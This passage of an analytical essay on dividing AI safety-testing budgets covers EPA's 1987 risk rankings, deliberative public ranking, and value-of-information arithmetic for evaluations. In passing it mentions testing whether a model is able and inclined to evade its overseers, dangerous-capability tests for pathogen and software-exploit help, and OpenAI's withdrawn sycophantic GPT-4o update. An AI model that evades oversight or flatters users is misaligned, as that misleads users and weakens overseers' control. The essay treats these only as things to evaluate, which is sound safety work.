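AI developers' thresholds follow specialists' threat models and leave out most of the public's leading fears. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had the reverse problem in the 1980s. Its spending followed public concern, and many of its own specialists came to believe that more serious dangers were getting too little attention. The agency spent more than a decade trying to reconcile the public's and the specialists' rankings of risks.

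### How EPA ranked 31 problems

In 1986 Lee Thomas, who ran EPA, asked the staff to compare the risks of all the environmental problems the agency might tackle. Their report, *Unfinished Business*, came out in February 1987. Richard Morgenstern, who headed EPA's policy analysis office at the time, explains how the staff made the comparison in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987).

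About 75 managers and specialists from every EPA programme spent around nine months on the comparison. They divided environmental problems into 31 areas that roughly matched the agency's existing programmes, such as pesticide residues on food and abandoned hazardous waste sites. Four groups each ranked the areas by a different kind of harm: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility or damaged buildings. The staff never merged the four rankings, which would have meant deciding how to weigh a polluted river against a case of cancer.

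The groups had expected to rely mainly on data but had much less than they had hoped. For toxic air pollutants, for example, they had reasonably good figures on about 30 chemicals, which together posed a moderately high health risk. Hundreds or even thousands of other chemicals might also count as toxic air pollutants. The 30 could account for a small part of the total risk, or most of it if EPA had studied the worst chemicals first, so the specialists had to use their judgement. Morgenstern calls the result expert opinion rather than objective analysis, although the participants ended up confident in it.

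They also agreed to ignore several things that matter to a final decision: how hard or expensive a risk would be to reduce, what benefits came from the activity that caused it, whether the law allowed EPA to act, whether people had accepted the risk voluntarily, and whether it fell on them fairly.

No problem ranked high for all four kinds of harm or low for all four. Global warming ranked high for ecological damage and low for health, while indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, ranked high for health and low for ecological damage. The Delphi study of AI risks doesn't show differences like these, because its experts rated each risk by whichever type of harm would be worst. Separate rankings for deaths, economic losses and damage to democracy would show developers which harms led experts to give a risk a high score.

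### Waste sites and indoor air

Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared its rankings with national polls from 1984 to 1986, which covered 15 problems. His comparison appeared in *Environmental Risk*, the November 1987 issue of EPA Journal. The last column below comes from Morgenstern's comparison of risk with the EPA's effort.

| Problem | EPA specialists | Public's order of concern | EPA's effort |
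|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low risk | 1st | High |
| Pesticide residues on food | High or medium risk | 7th | Low |
| Indoor air pollution | High health risk | 10th | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High health risk | 11th | Low |
| Global warming | High ecological risk, low health risk | 15th | Low |

Both lists did put outdoor air pollution near the top. The pollsters and the task force used different categories and questions, so only the large gaps between the lists mean much.

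Hazardous waste was the most striking of these. The task force knew how worried people were and checked its ranking twice, but concluded that too few people lived near the sites for the national risk to be large. The public partly agreed that few people were exposed. In the polls EPA Journal reported, 76% called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 36% knew of toxic waste problems in their own community and 16% thought any was close enough to threaten their health. People were apparently judging how bad the problem was for those who had it. The task force had agreed to leave out questions of fairness, such as whether a severe danger to a few people should come before a milder danger to many.

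Nearly everyone breathes indoor air, but the pollution in it comes from familiar sources and there is seldom a company to blame. Few people demanded that EPA act, and the agency did little.

Morgenstern concluded that EPA's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks". The main reason was that Congress responded to voters' complaints by passing laws with deadlines, and EPA could not excuse a missed deadline by saying it had been working on a more dangerous problem. Established programmes also had years of monitoring data to justify larger budgets, while new problems had hardly any. Biological weapons have a similar advantage in AI testing.

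### Low risk or well controlled?

The task force measured the risks that remained with existing controls in place. Morgenstern warned that some problems looked small because EPA had worked hard on them. For example, the risk from factories and towns polluting rivers might return if the agency stopped paying attention. A mismatch between risk and effort therefore does not prove that an agency is wasting money. EPA could use the rankings to identify problems that might need more work, but a low ranking did not show that it was safe to cut back.

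Suppose one hazard would kill 1,000 people a year without controls, and a programme prevents 950 of those deaths. A second hazard has no programme and kills 200 people a year. A ranking by remaining risk would put the second hazard first, because it kills 200 people a year and the first now kills 50. If an agency moved the programme's whole budget to the second hazard, it could save at most 200 people a year, and 950 more might die from the first.

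This caution applied less to some low-ranked problems, such as hazardous waste. EPA had no long history of controlling it, so past effort could not explain its low ranking. Morgenstern suspected that some money should move from such areas to neglected ones. The first steps on a neglected problem, such as research and public education, are usually cheap and useful, while later steps cost more and achieve less. He acknowledged that EPA had not done the analysis to confirm this.

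The same mistake is possible with AI. Few people may get help with a weapon from a model that blocks such requests, but that does not make the tests behind the block unnecessary. The Delphi panel avoided part of the problem by estimating each risk with and without new protections. But its "business as usual" estimates still included the effect of protections that developers already have, so they do not show what would happen if a company dropped its existing tests.

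### The scientists' review

In 1989 William Reilly, Thomas's successor, asked the EPA's Science Advisory Board to review the rankings. The board appointed 39 specialists from universities, state governments, industry and public interest groups. Their report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), praised the attempt to compare risks but found serious faults in the method.

The list itself was flawed because it mixed pollutants with sources of pollution, such as oil spills, and with exposed groups, such as workers. A single danger could fall into several categories or none. The list also followed EPA's programmes, so it left out habitat destruction, which no programme covered. An AI developer that ranked only the harms it already tests for would similarly leave out any harm its tests don't cover.

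The board's health specialists doubted that anyone could rank health risks accurately with the data available. They named outdoor air pollution, workers' exposure to chemicals, indoor pollution and contaminated drinking water as the four problems with the strongest evidence of high risk. The ecology specialists sorted problems into high, medium and low bands but did not rank them within each band. They put habitat destruction, the loss of species, damage to the ozone layer and climate change in the high band because these problems affected huge areas and some of the damage was permanent. The board argued that the government should act on incomplete evidence for risks of this kind and treat the cost as an insurance premium.

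The first of the board's ten recommendations was to direct effort to "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction". The largest risks may not offer such opportunities if nobody knows how to reduce them. The board also wanted better data, as much concern for ecosystems as for human health, and risk estimates to guide EPA's plans and budget.

The EPA Science Advisory Board accepted that public views of risk include values such as justice, which government has a duty to protect, and concluded that science should not be the "sole determinant" of policy. The Board wanted EPA to listen carefully to the public and balance public views against the science, but none of the ten recommendations describes how to do that balancing. The only recommendation devoted to the public is about improving its understanding of risk, which assumes that the public will do most of the learning.

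### What EPA did with the rankings

Reilly promoted the new approach energetically. In EPA Journal's spring 1991 issue, *Setting Environmental Priorities*, he recalled a senator's advice not to let the agency be "transported by middle-class enthusiasms". He also noted that the new Clean Air Act amendments matched the board's priorities. But Congress completed that law within weeks of the report's publication, so the report can't have influenced it much.

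EPA assessed every proposed change to its 1991 budget by how much it would raise or lower risk, according to *Environmental Protection* (1991), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. But the agency had little freedom to act on these assessments. It administered about a dozen major laws with different and sometimes conflicting standards, and it could move no more than $1 million between items in the same part of the budget without Congress's formal approval. GAO urged Congress to take relative risk into account when setting EPA's funding, and to consider whether a single environmental law would help.

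About ten years later, EPA officials told a congressional committee that the agency used comparisons of risk to choose research topics and to help schedule emission rules for 174 types of pollution source. It had also spent about $1 million a year during the 1990s helping states, cities and Native American tribes make their own rankings. Many of these projects involved members of the public, companies and environmental groups, whereas EPA staff had made the 1987 rankings alone.

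The officials insisted that the agency had never set its priorities mechanically from a ranking and probably never would. EPA had to respond to problems that a community believed were pressing, even if they ranked low. After thirteen years, the expert ranking had become one consideration among many. This is the agency's own account, and officials had reasons to present the policy as a success, but it is believable partly because its claims are so modest.

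An AI company has more freedom to set its priorities than EPA had, because no law determines how Anthropic or OpenAI divides most of its testing budget. Either company could change its priorities within weeks, but no elected body has approved those priorities. Congress made it hard for EPA to follow its experts, but it also gave the public a legitimate way to bring its concerns into the agency's work, and AI developers offer few equivalents.

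### The case against ranking

Supporters and critics of EPA's approach met in Annapolis, Maryland, in November 1992. *Worst things first?* (Finkel and Golding, 1994) collects the papers from that meeting and compares the agency's method with three alternatives.

The biologist Barry Commoner argued for preventing pollution by changing how industry makes things. On this view, ranking the risks that remain after production takes too much of the production system for granted. The sociologist Robert Bullard objected that risk ranking neglects who gets hurt. Poor and minority communities often live with several sources of pollution at once, and a national total can make their situation look unimportant. Nicholas Ashford, who studied technology and policy at MIT, wanted government to look for problems that new technology could solve and push industry towards the solutions.

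Other critics worried that collecting enough data for a careful ranking could take years, during which obvious and urgent problems would go untreated. Many also doubted that risk estimates were precise enough to settle close decisions.

Each of these objections has an equivalent in AI testing. Bullard's is the most important, because an average over all users can hide severe harm to a few. If a model handles 99.9% of conversations well but its failures are concentrated among suicidal teenagers, the average is the wrong measure. Ashford's approach suits harms that a developer can prevent by changing the product's design. In the Turkish mathematics experiment, a tutoring version of the chatbot removed most of the damage to learning, and the researchers didn't need to know how skill loss ranked against other risks to try it.

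The complaint about delay is strong in a field that changes this fast. The Delphi panel finished its work in November 2025, and by April 2026 Anthropic had a model that it considered too capable for general release. A developer can reduce the problem by updating rankings often and keeping them rough. Without a ranking, a company that can't run every test still has to leave some out, and outsiders have a harder time seeing why.

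### Deliberative ranking

The public took part in the 1987 comparison only through opinion polls, which people answered quickly and without the specialists' information. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a procedure that gives everyone the same information and time to discuss it (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001, *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*). For practice, they invented Centerville Middle School, whose pupils face 22 dangers, from lightning to team sports.

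The organisers first write a short summary of each risk in a standard format. Each summary gives the expected number of deaths, injuries and illnesses, and the most deaths that a single event could cause. It also covers qualities that matter to the public, such as how well scientists understand the risk and how far pupils and parents can control it. EPA's task force had deliberately left out qualities like control.

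Participants read the summaries and rank the risks on their own. They then discuss the risks in a small group and agree on a joint ranking. Afterwards, each person ranks them again privately. This final ranking matters because someone may go along with a group without being convinced.

The method also includes a check on whether people's rankings reflect what they care about. Participants state how much weight they give to each attribute, and the organisers calculate the ranking that those weights imply. In an invented example, a parent gives 50 points to deaths, 30 to injuries and illness, and 20 to the worst single event. Each risk has a score from 0 to 1 on each attribute:

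| Risk | Deaths (50) | Injuries and illness (30) | Worst event (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 + 3 + 20 = 33 |
| Team sports | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5 + 30 + 0 = 35 |

By these weights, sports are slightly worse than fire. If the parent had ranked fire far above sports, they should reconsider either the ranking or the weights. The parent may care more about disasters than the weights suggest, or may have pictured a burning school and forgotten how rarely that happens. The calculation doesn't show which answer is right, and the parent can change either.

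In the second paper of the series, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) tested the procedure on 218 risk managers. For both individuals and groups, the direct rankings were reasonably consistent with those calculated from the weights they gave each attribute. Participants were satisfied with the process and the result. Different people and groups also produced similar rankings, even when they weighted the attributes differently. Consistency and agreement were lower for one set of hazards the researchers called high-variance risks.

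The agreement on rankings is encouraging for joint decisions, because a group may not need to settle its differences over values before agreeing on which risks come first. But every participant managed risks professionally, so the experiment couldn't show whether the procedure brings the public and experts together. The school's dangers were also ordinary ones, for which accident and health statistics exist.

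Lundberg and Willis (2016) applied the method to less certain risks in *Deliberative Risk Ranking to Inform Homeland Security Strategic Planning*. Their hazards included hurricanes and pandemic flu, but also cyberattacks and a terrorist nuclear explosion, which has never happened. They again found enough consistency, agreement and participant satisfaction to consider the method suitable. This makes it more plausible that the method could work for AI risks, although satisfied participants can still be wrong about how likely a nuclear attack is.

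### Would better information close the gap?

Allen thought information would help with some environmental problems, and he expected people to rank global warming much higher once they knew more about it. But he also recognised that the public and EPA's specialists had been answering different questions. A fact sheet can correct a mistaken belief about how many people live near a waste site, but readers who accept the correct number may still disagree about whether those people deserve priority.

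For AI, the German survey suggests that summarizing the evidence would do little to settle the disagreement over job losses, which was mainly about values. A summary could change minds about loss of human control if it were clear what the summary should contain.

Writing an honest summary is harder for AI risks than it was for a school. Readers might rank AI catastrophe near the bottom of the list if they saw only the forecasting tournaments' estimates, and near the top if they saw only the Delphi panel's much higher figures. An honest summary would give both, with their definitions of catastrophe, and the organisers should have people who disagree about AI check it before anyone uses it.

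To find out how much of the gap between public and expert rankings comes from missing information, researchers would need to have both groups rank the same AI harms before and after reading the same summaries. A third ranking, after group discussion, would let them measure the effect of discussion separately from the effect of reading. If the two groups' rankings moved closer after reading, the first rankings partly reflected unfamiliarity with the subject. If they stayed apart, a developer would have better grounds for treating the public's ranking as a considered judgement.

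### Public deliberation about AI

AI companies and governments have organised several exercises in which members of the public gave considered opinions. Most of these exercises were about how AI should behave or who should govern it, and few covered which harms developers should test for.

The best-known example is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology. Anthropic trains its models partly on a list of written principles called a "constitution". About 1,000 Americans used an online platform to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, but did not discuss the proposals face to face.

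In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) turned the public's most widely supported statements into a constitution that overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. They then trained one small model on each constitution. They report that the models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, while the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories.

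In 2024 Anthropic added a principle about respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, and credited this exercise. But the public influenced only the training. The researchers chose the tests, which were mostly standard ones, and the participants had no say in what would count as failure.

OpenAI's work followed a similar pattern. In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and it later formed a team for what it calls collective alignment. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to compare possible answers to contentious questions, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec. The two mostly agreed, and OpenAI revised some passages where they didn't. Changing a rule can indirectly change a test if testers measure whether a model obeys that rule. But the participants weren't choosing between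 tests, such as one for emotional dependence and one for hacking.

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, in partnership with OpenAI, showed about 1,000 Americans pairs of statements about AI risks and asked them to choose the more important one in each pair. The organisers wanted the results to inform the evaluation of models. OpenAI's later Preparedness Framework does not list public priorities among the ways the company identifies risks, so any influence the exercise had is hard to see.

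Governments and civil society groups have held assemblies closer to the Carnegie Mellon model, in which participants hear from specialists and talk at length. During its presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to write messages about AI for European leaders. In Britain, a People's Panel of 11 members followed the events around the government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and made recommendations. Panels this small can explore people's reasons but can't give a reliable national ranking. They also addressed their advice to governments, which don't decide what is in a company's evaluation suite.

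In 2023, Meta held a much larger forum with Stanford University, involving 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, met in small groups online and questioned experts. They answered the same survey before and after so that changes in their views could be measured. But the forum was about how chatbots should behave, including whether they should draw on a user's past conversations.

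As far as is publicly known, none of these exercises has added a test that can stop a release or changed the score at which a developer holds back a release. The organisers rarely asked for such a decision, and no company had promised to act on one, so this record doesn't show that deliberation fails. EPA's experience suggests that a promise to act matters as much as the quality of the discussion. The agency's leaders admired the ranking its specialists produced, but most of the budget remained allocated as the law required.

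The public has had a more direct effect on tests run outside the companies. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project launched Weval, an online platform where specialists and community groups can write tests and run them on leading models. A group worried about bad advice to tenants, for instance, can specify what a good answer must contain and publish each model's score, though developers have no obligation to look at the results.

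## How to divide testing effort

A test helps a developer decide about a release only if some result would change what the developer does. Testing for a harm, even a severe or widely feared one, is a poor use of money if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result. Economists use the term "value of information" for how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by running a test before deciding.

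### The value of a perfect test

Suppose a new model has a dangerous property with probability p. If it does, and the developer releases it without safeguards, the harm is L. Safeguards cost S, which is less than L, and remove the harm completely. S includes the inconvenience to users whose harmless requests the safeguards block. L and S are in the same unit, such as millions of dollars.

Without a test, releasing the model as it is costs pL on average, and adding safeguards costs S for certain. The developer picks the cheaper option, so its expected cost is min(pL, S), the smaller of the two. A perfect test lets it add safeguards only when the model is dangerous, which costs pS on average. The value of the test is the difference:

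value = min(pL, S) − pS

Three illustrative cases, each with S = 50, show how this works.

The first is a rare catastrophe, with p = 0.02 and L = 10,000. The expected loss is 200, so without a test the developer would pay 50 for safeguards. With a test it pays 50 only one time in fifty, or 1 on average, so the test is worth 49. If p is really 0.002, a tenth of the forecast, the expected loss falls to 20 and the test is still worth 20 − 0.1 = 19.9.

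The second is a near-certain everyday harm, with p = 0.9 and L = 100. The expected loss of 90 already justifies safeguards, and the test would show they were unnecessary only one time in ten, so the test is worth 50 − 45 = 5. Doctors reason the same way about malaria. Where the disease is common, a fever is enough reason to treat a child if no test is available, as *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains.

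The third is an uncertain everyday harm, with p = 0.2 and L = 100. Here the developer would release the model without safeguards, at an expected loss of 20, and the test is worth 20 − 10 = 10.

A test is most valuable when pL equals S, because the developer then has no good reason to prefer either option. In the everyday cases, this happens at p = 0.5, and a perfect test is worth 25. A larger expected harm therefore doesn't always make a test more valuable. The near-certain harm's expected loss is more than four times the uncertain harm's, but testing for it is worth half as much.

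L has to include harm to people outside the company. A developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the losses from the catastrophe would set L at 1,000. It would release the model without safeguards if it had no test, and it would value the test at 19 instead of 49.

### What public rankings can change

Suppose the public considers the uncertain everyday harm three times as bad as the developer had assumed, so L rises from 100 to 300. The expected loss becomes 60, so the developer would now add safeguards without a test, and the value of the test rises from 10 to 50 − 10 = 40. Tripling L in the other two cases leaves the values of the tests at 49 and 5, because the developer would have added safeguards anyway.

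Public values therefore matter most for harms that a developer would otherwise not address. They can add a loss that the developer had not counted, such as a student's weaker grasp of algebra, or change how much a loss counts. They also affect S, since users can judge how much a chatbot's refusal of a harmless question bothers them. A deliberative ranking is a better source for these weights than a quick poll.

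A ranking can't show whether a model has a capability. Even if every respondent in a national survey feared that a chatbot could design a virus, p would not change. But people's direct experience can help a developer estimate p. For example, teachers who report that their students' thinking has declined provide evidence about how often that harm occurs.

### Tests that change no decision

A test has no value for a decision if the same action is best whatever the result, and the resources spent on it are wasted. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) states this rule and cautions against judging tests one at a time, because several may be useful only together. For example, a developer might hold back a model only if it is both able and inclined to evade its overseers. Testing only ability or only inclination would then not change the release decision, but testing both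 could.

By this standard, tests of office work have no value for the release decision, because no score on them would lead OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to hold a model back. They may still be valuable to others. For example, a government deciding whether to pay for retraining can use the same formula, with S as the cost of the programme and L as the cost of the unemployment it would prevent.

Even a catastrophe test contributes nothing to a release decision if the company would release its model whatever the result, for example because a rival had just released one. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, similarly prove that evaluating AI agents already in use doesn't reduce a company's expected losses if the company can't make repairs or has fixed its repair schedule in advance. They conclude that nobody can judge an evaluation budget separately from the budget for acting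 on the results.

Repeating a test whose answer is almost certain also adds little. Anthropic concluded in September that its latest model could help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon. If the chance that its successor can do so is 95%, a perfect test of that ability is worth only 2.5 in the catastrophe example (50 − 47.5). The money would be better spent testing whether the safeguards work or whether the model can help create a new weapon, because those answers are less certain. Similarly, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) recommends balancing tests for more severe dangers with tests for abilities close to what the best models can already do.

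### Imperfect tests

In practice, tests of dangerous abilities are imperfect because they measure substitutes for those abilities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen.

Doctors face the same problem with diagnostic tests, and the formula that Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, use for patients also works for models. Let d be the share of dangerous models that a test detects and c the share of safe models that it clears. If the developer would otherwise release without safeguards, the test's value is

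p × d × (L − S) − (1 − p) × (1 − c) × S

The first term is the saving from dangers the test catches, and the second is the cost of safeguards added because of false alarms. If the developer would otherwise add safeguards, the value is

(1 − p) × c × S − p × (1 − d) × (L − S)

The first term is the saving on safeguards that safe models don't need, and the second is the loss from dangerous models that the test wrongly clears. When the total is negative, the developer should ignore the test, so its value is zero.

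The table compares a perfect test with one that detects 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones.

| Illustrative case | Best choice without a test | Perfect test | Imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare catastrophe (p = 0.02, L = 10,000) | Add safeguards | 49 | 4.3 |
| Same, with the forecast ten times too high (p = 0.002) | Release without them | 19.9 | 10.9 |
| Near-certain everyday harm (p = 0.9, L = 100) | Add safeguards | 5 | 0 |
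| Uncertain everyday harm (p = 0.2, L = 100) | Release without them | 10 | 4 |
| Same, with L tripled by public values | Add safeguards | 40 | 26 |

The catastrophe test loses more than 90% of its value if the developer would have added safeguards anyway. The test can then save money only when a good result leads the developer to skip them, and it wrongly clears one in five dangerous models. If it detected fewer than about 78% of dangerous models, the developer would do better to ignore it and add safeguards every time. If it detected 95%, it would be worth about 34. Making one catastrophe test more sensitive can therefore be worth more than adding several tests of everyday harms.

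The imperfect catastrophe test is worth more than twice as much with the lower forecast (10.9 against 4.3). Given that forecast, the developer would have released the model without safeguards if it had not run the test, so every danger detected adds to the test's value.

Adding more tests of the same kind is an inefficient way to make up for poor ones. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) models a developer choosing among 1,000 unacceptable candidates and 10 acceptable ones. Each test passes 30% of the unacceptable models and fails 5% of the acceptable ones, and a model must pass every test. If the tests err independently, the developer needs eight to be 99% sure that a model that passes is acceptable. If their errors are moderately correlated, because similar tests tend to miss the same flaws, the developer needs 74. With a stronger correlation, the developer needs 5,182, and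 the tests would reject more than 90% of the acceptable models. These figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured on real test suites, but they show that adding a different kind of test is often more useful than adding another similar one.

Benchmark scores overlap in practice too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They could predict a model's other scores from its results on five of them, with a median error of about four points. They caution that a predictable benchmark can still show where a model fails or whether it has already seen the questions. The benchmarks mostly measured abilities such as mathematics and coding, so the results don't show that a model that codes well will also treat a suicidal user well.

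### What tests cost

A developer should subtract a test's cost from its value, and costs vary widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that running one AI agent on eight public benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in model usage fees. For some models, a single coding benchmark costs thousands of dollars, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). Studies with people are far slower and more expensive than either, because researchers need ethical approval and have to recruit and supervise participants (*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, 2026). This is a particular disadvantage for tests of dependence and lost skills.

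Suppose the better catastrophe test is worth 34 and needs 10 units of budget, while the imperfect test of the uncertain everyday harm is worth 4 and needs 0.5. The everyday test returns 8 per unit and the catastrophe test only 3.4. Both are worth running, but a developer with only 10 units can't run both and should choose the catastrophe test, because 34 is more than 4. Choosing by value per unit works well for many small tests but badly when one important test uses up most of the budget.

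A cheap screening test can reduce the cost of testing. For example, a screening test might cost 1, detect 99% of dangerous models and clear 70% of safe ones. The developer would run the expensive test only on the models it flags, about 31% of the total, and the average cost per model would fall from 10 to about 4.1. If the two tests err independently, the pair is worth about 36, slightly more than the expensive test alone, because a safe model has two chances to be cleared. Correlated errors would reduce that advantage, but most of the saving would remain.

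### Published methods

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work on choosing AI evaluations this way. Its contributors include staff of the European AI Office and researchers from RAND and METR. European Union law requires regulators to act proportionately, so they need a way to decide how much testing they can demand from a company. Under the paper's approach, an evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about a risk, necessary if no less burdensome test would be as informative, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

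They apply this to three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The first takes the least effort and shows the model which code contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could. The second test is more realistic and harder to set up, while the third covers many more flaws and appears to take the most effort. A regulator could begin with the first test and require the others only if the model did well or there were other signs of high risk.

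Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a settled method for measuring how informative an evaluation is or weighing that against its burden. They also compare tests of the same risk, which is easier than choosing between a test for cyberattacks and one for emotional dependence.

Chemical regulators have made such calculations for longer. The official US inventory lists more than 86,000 chemicals, and scientists have studied only a small fraction in detail. In *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) include the cost of waiting for a result as well as the cost of the test. They cite an earlier analysis that found lifelong cancer studies in rodents, a standard test, were not cost-effective for most chemicals. A related study, *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty*,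 found that making a test five times cheaper or faster could matter more than making it five times more precise, at least for simple decisions.

People go on breathing or drinking a suspect chemical while scientists study it, but an unreleased AI model can't harm the public while it is being tested. Delaying its release deprives users of its benefits and weakens the developer's position in the market. The chemical is a better comparison for harms such as dependence, which continue among users of existing models while researchers run a long trial.

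### Following expert forecasts alone

A developer could divide its testing budget entirely according to specialists' forecasts. This works best for rare, severe dangers that most people are unaware of, such as a model helping someone make a new pathogen. The catastrophe example shows that a test can be worth running even when the forecast is ten times too high.

However, the usual way of applying expert forecasts doesn't produce the best set of tests. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, which advises organisations to rank risks by probability times impact and divide their efforts to reduce them in proportion. That is sensible for reducing risks, but for testing it would put the near-certain everyday harm well ahead of the uncertain one, even though testing for the uncertain one is worth more. It would also spend money on testing for risks such as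 the concentration of power, about which a test of a single model reveals little.

Poorly known probabilities are a more serious problem. The middle half of the outbreak forecasts in the second biosecurity survey ran from 0.005% to 1%. Specialists could disagree as widely about whether a particular model is dangerous, although those forecasts were about a different question. In the catastrophe example, a perfect test would be worth 0.5 if the probability were 0.005% and 49.5 if it were 1%.

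This disagreement doesn't justify skipping the test. A developer that finds both ends of the range equally believable should use their average, about 0.5%, which makes the test worth nearly 50. But the average depends almost entirely on the higher figure, so one very worried group of experts can determine the budget. The developer should check whether that group has evidence that the others lack. If a danger appears in two of the experts' categories, as a biological weapon made with AI does in the Delphi study, the developer should give it only one share of the budget.

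Another objection is that a virologist has no special authority to choose L for other people, because choosing L means deciding how a death compares with a lost career or a less capable generation of students. A developer that follows only experts will either adopt their values without saying so or count only the losses that are easiest to measure.

### Matching effort to public worry

At the other extreme, a developer could divide testing effort in proportion to how worried people are about each risk. The argument for this is democratic, since users and bystanders will suffer most of the harm and never agreed to the risk. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, which concerns electromagnetic fields, describes a similar dispute over whether public concern should trigger precautions. Supporters argue that a society's values should determine how much protection it gets. Opponents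 reply that perceptions are easier to manipulate than scientific assessments.

The economist Paul Portney devised a thought experiment about this problem in *Trouble in Happyville* (1992). All 1,000 adults in a town believe that a natural substance in their drinking water causes cancer, and each would pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The world's ten best risk assessors find no sign that the substance is harmful, but the residents don't believe them. Portney asked readers whether the benefit of removing it was $1 million a year, nothing or something in between.

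*Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) shows that an official who is sure the residents are wrong may still choose to clean the water, because the residents' behaviour has real effects. For example, they might spend money on bottled water or stop drinking enough. An official who cares only about cancer would ignore these effects and say nothing. Similarly, a student who gives up a promising career because of an exaggerated fear of AI suffers a real loss. A credible test could prevent that loss by correcting the fear. No test would do so in Happyville, because the residents don't trust the testers.

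The rule would also spread the budget too evenly. In Anthropic's survey, at least a quarter of respondents worried about each of the 20 harms, so job loss, at 64%, would receive at most 12% of the budget, and no harm could receive more than about two and a half times as much as any other. A laboratory trial that needs a large share would be impossible. The division would also depend on how the survey grouped harms. If it had listed fraud, scams and misinformation separately, deception would have received three shares.

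Worry reflects probability as well as severity, so a developer can also easily count probability twice. Suppose people worry about the uncertain everyday harm three times as much as experts do, but only because they think it three times as likely. A developer that responds by tripling L will value the test at 40. If the public is right about the probability, the correct value is 20 (p = 0.6 and L = 100). If the experts are right, it is 10. A developer can use survey results as weights only if the survey asked about likelihood and badness separately, as the German survey did.

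People may also be willing to pay a lot to reduce a danger that doesn't affect them. In *The Perception and Excessive Valuation of Small, Publicized Drinking Water Risks*, a survey about chemicals from plastic bottles, weedkiller and traces of medicines, even people who weren't sure they were exposed would pay a great deal to reduce the risk. Publicity can also lead people to overvalue AI risks, and testing budgets that followed publicity would change with the news.

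### A minimum for every major concern

Under a third rule, the developer runs at least a basic test for every major public or expert concern and puts the remaining effort where it expects the most value. The best reason for this rule is that the first test for one concern usually reveals more than the tenth test for another.

Bova and colleagues' model of dangerous-capability testing illustrates this. In its simplest form, the chance of detecting that an AI model has crossed a threshold is 1 − e^(−rx), where x is how far past the threshold the AI model is and r is how densely tests cover that range. With x = 1, raising r from 0 to 1 increases the chance of detection from zero to 63%. Raising r to 2 adds 23 percentage points, and raising it to 4 adds only 12 more. If two harms would cause similar losses, the developer should start testing for the second before quadrupling the density of tests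 for the first.

Some harms are plainly neglected. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the published documentation of seven families of AI models and found that deskilling and addiction received little attention. At leading AI conferences in 2025, only 10 of about 18,000 papers concerned cognitive and mental health harms of this kind, and none was about deskilling. A keyword search will miss some relevant work, but it would have to miss a great deal to change this conclusion. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that researchers and companies choose harms that the law covers, that customers notice, that are easy to identify or that promise quick results. They also think academics follow the industry's interests. None of these reasons implies that the neglected harms are minor.

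A minimum also protects against surprises. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew, and even a crude test might have prompted a closer look. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) suggests a compatible method, which starts with a set of mandatory benchmarks and then adds others to cover as much as possible within the budget.

The main danger is that a company runs a low-effort test to look responsive. *twitter thread on ai safety evals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the concern that much of the work on safety evaluations follows the reasoning "Something must be done. This is something. Therefore this must be done." The post singles out attempts to predict a model's economic effects by testing the model alone. A company could ask a model ten questions about careers and announce that it had tested for job loss,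 which would leave the public worse informed than before.

Too many tests can also make the important results harder to see. *From More to Better* (2026) recommends giving every evaluation a clear role in decisions. Some should help developers fix a weakness, while others should guard against rare, damaging failures, and a bad result on one of these may be enough to block a launch. A minimum is useful only if each basic test can detect a real problem and a bad result leads to a larger study or a repair. If no such test exists, the developer should say so and pay for research to develop one.

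The minimum also has to be small. If 20 concerns each received 4% of the budget, only 20% would remain for everything else. Grouping concerns into broad bands and merging overlapping fears into single entries would keep the list short.

### Separate budgets

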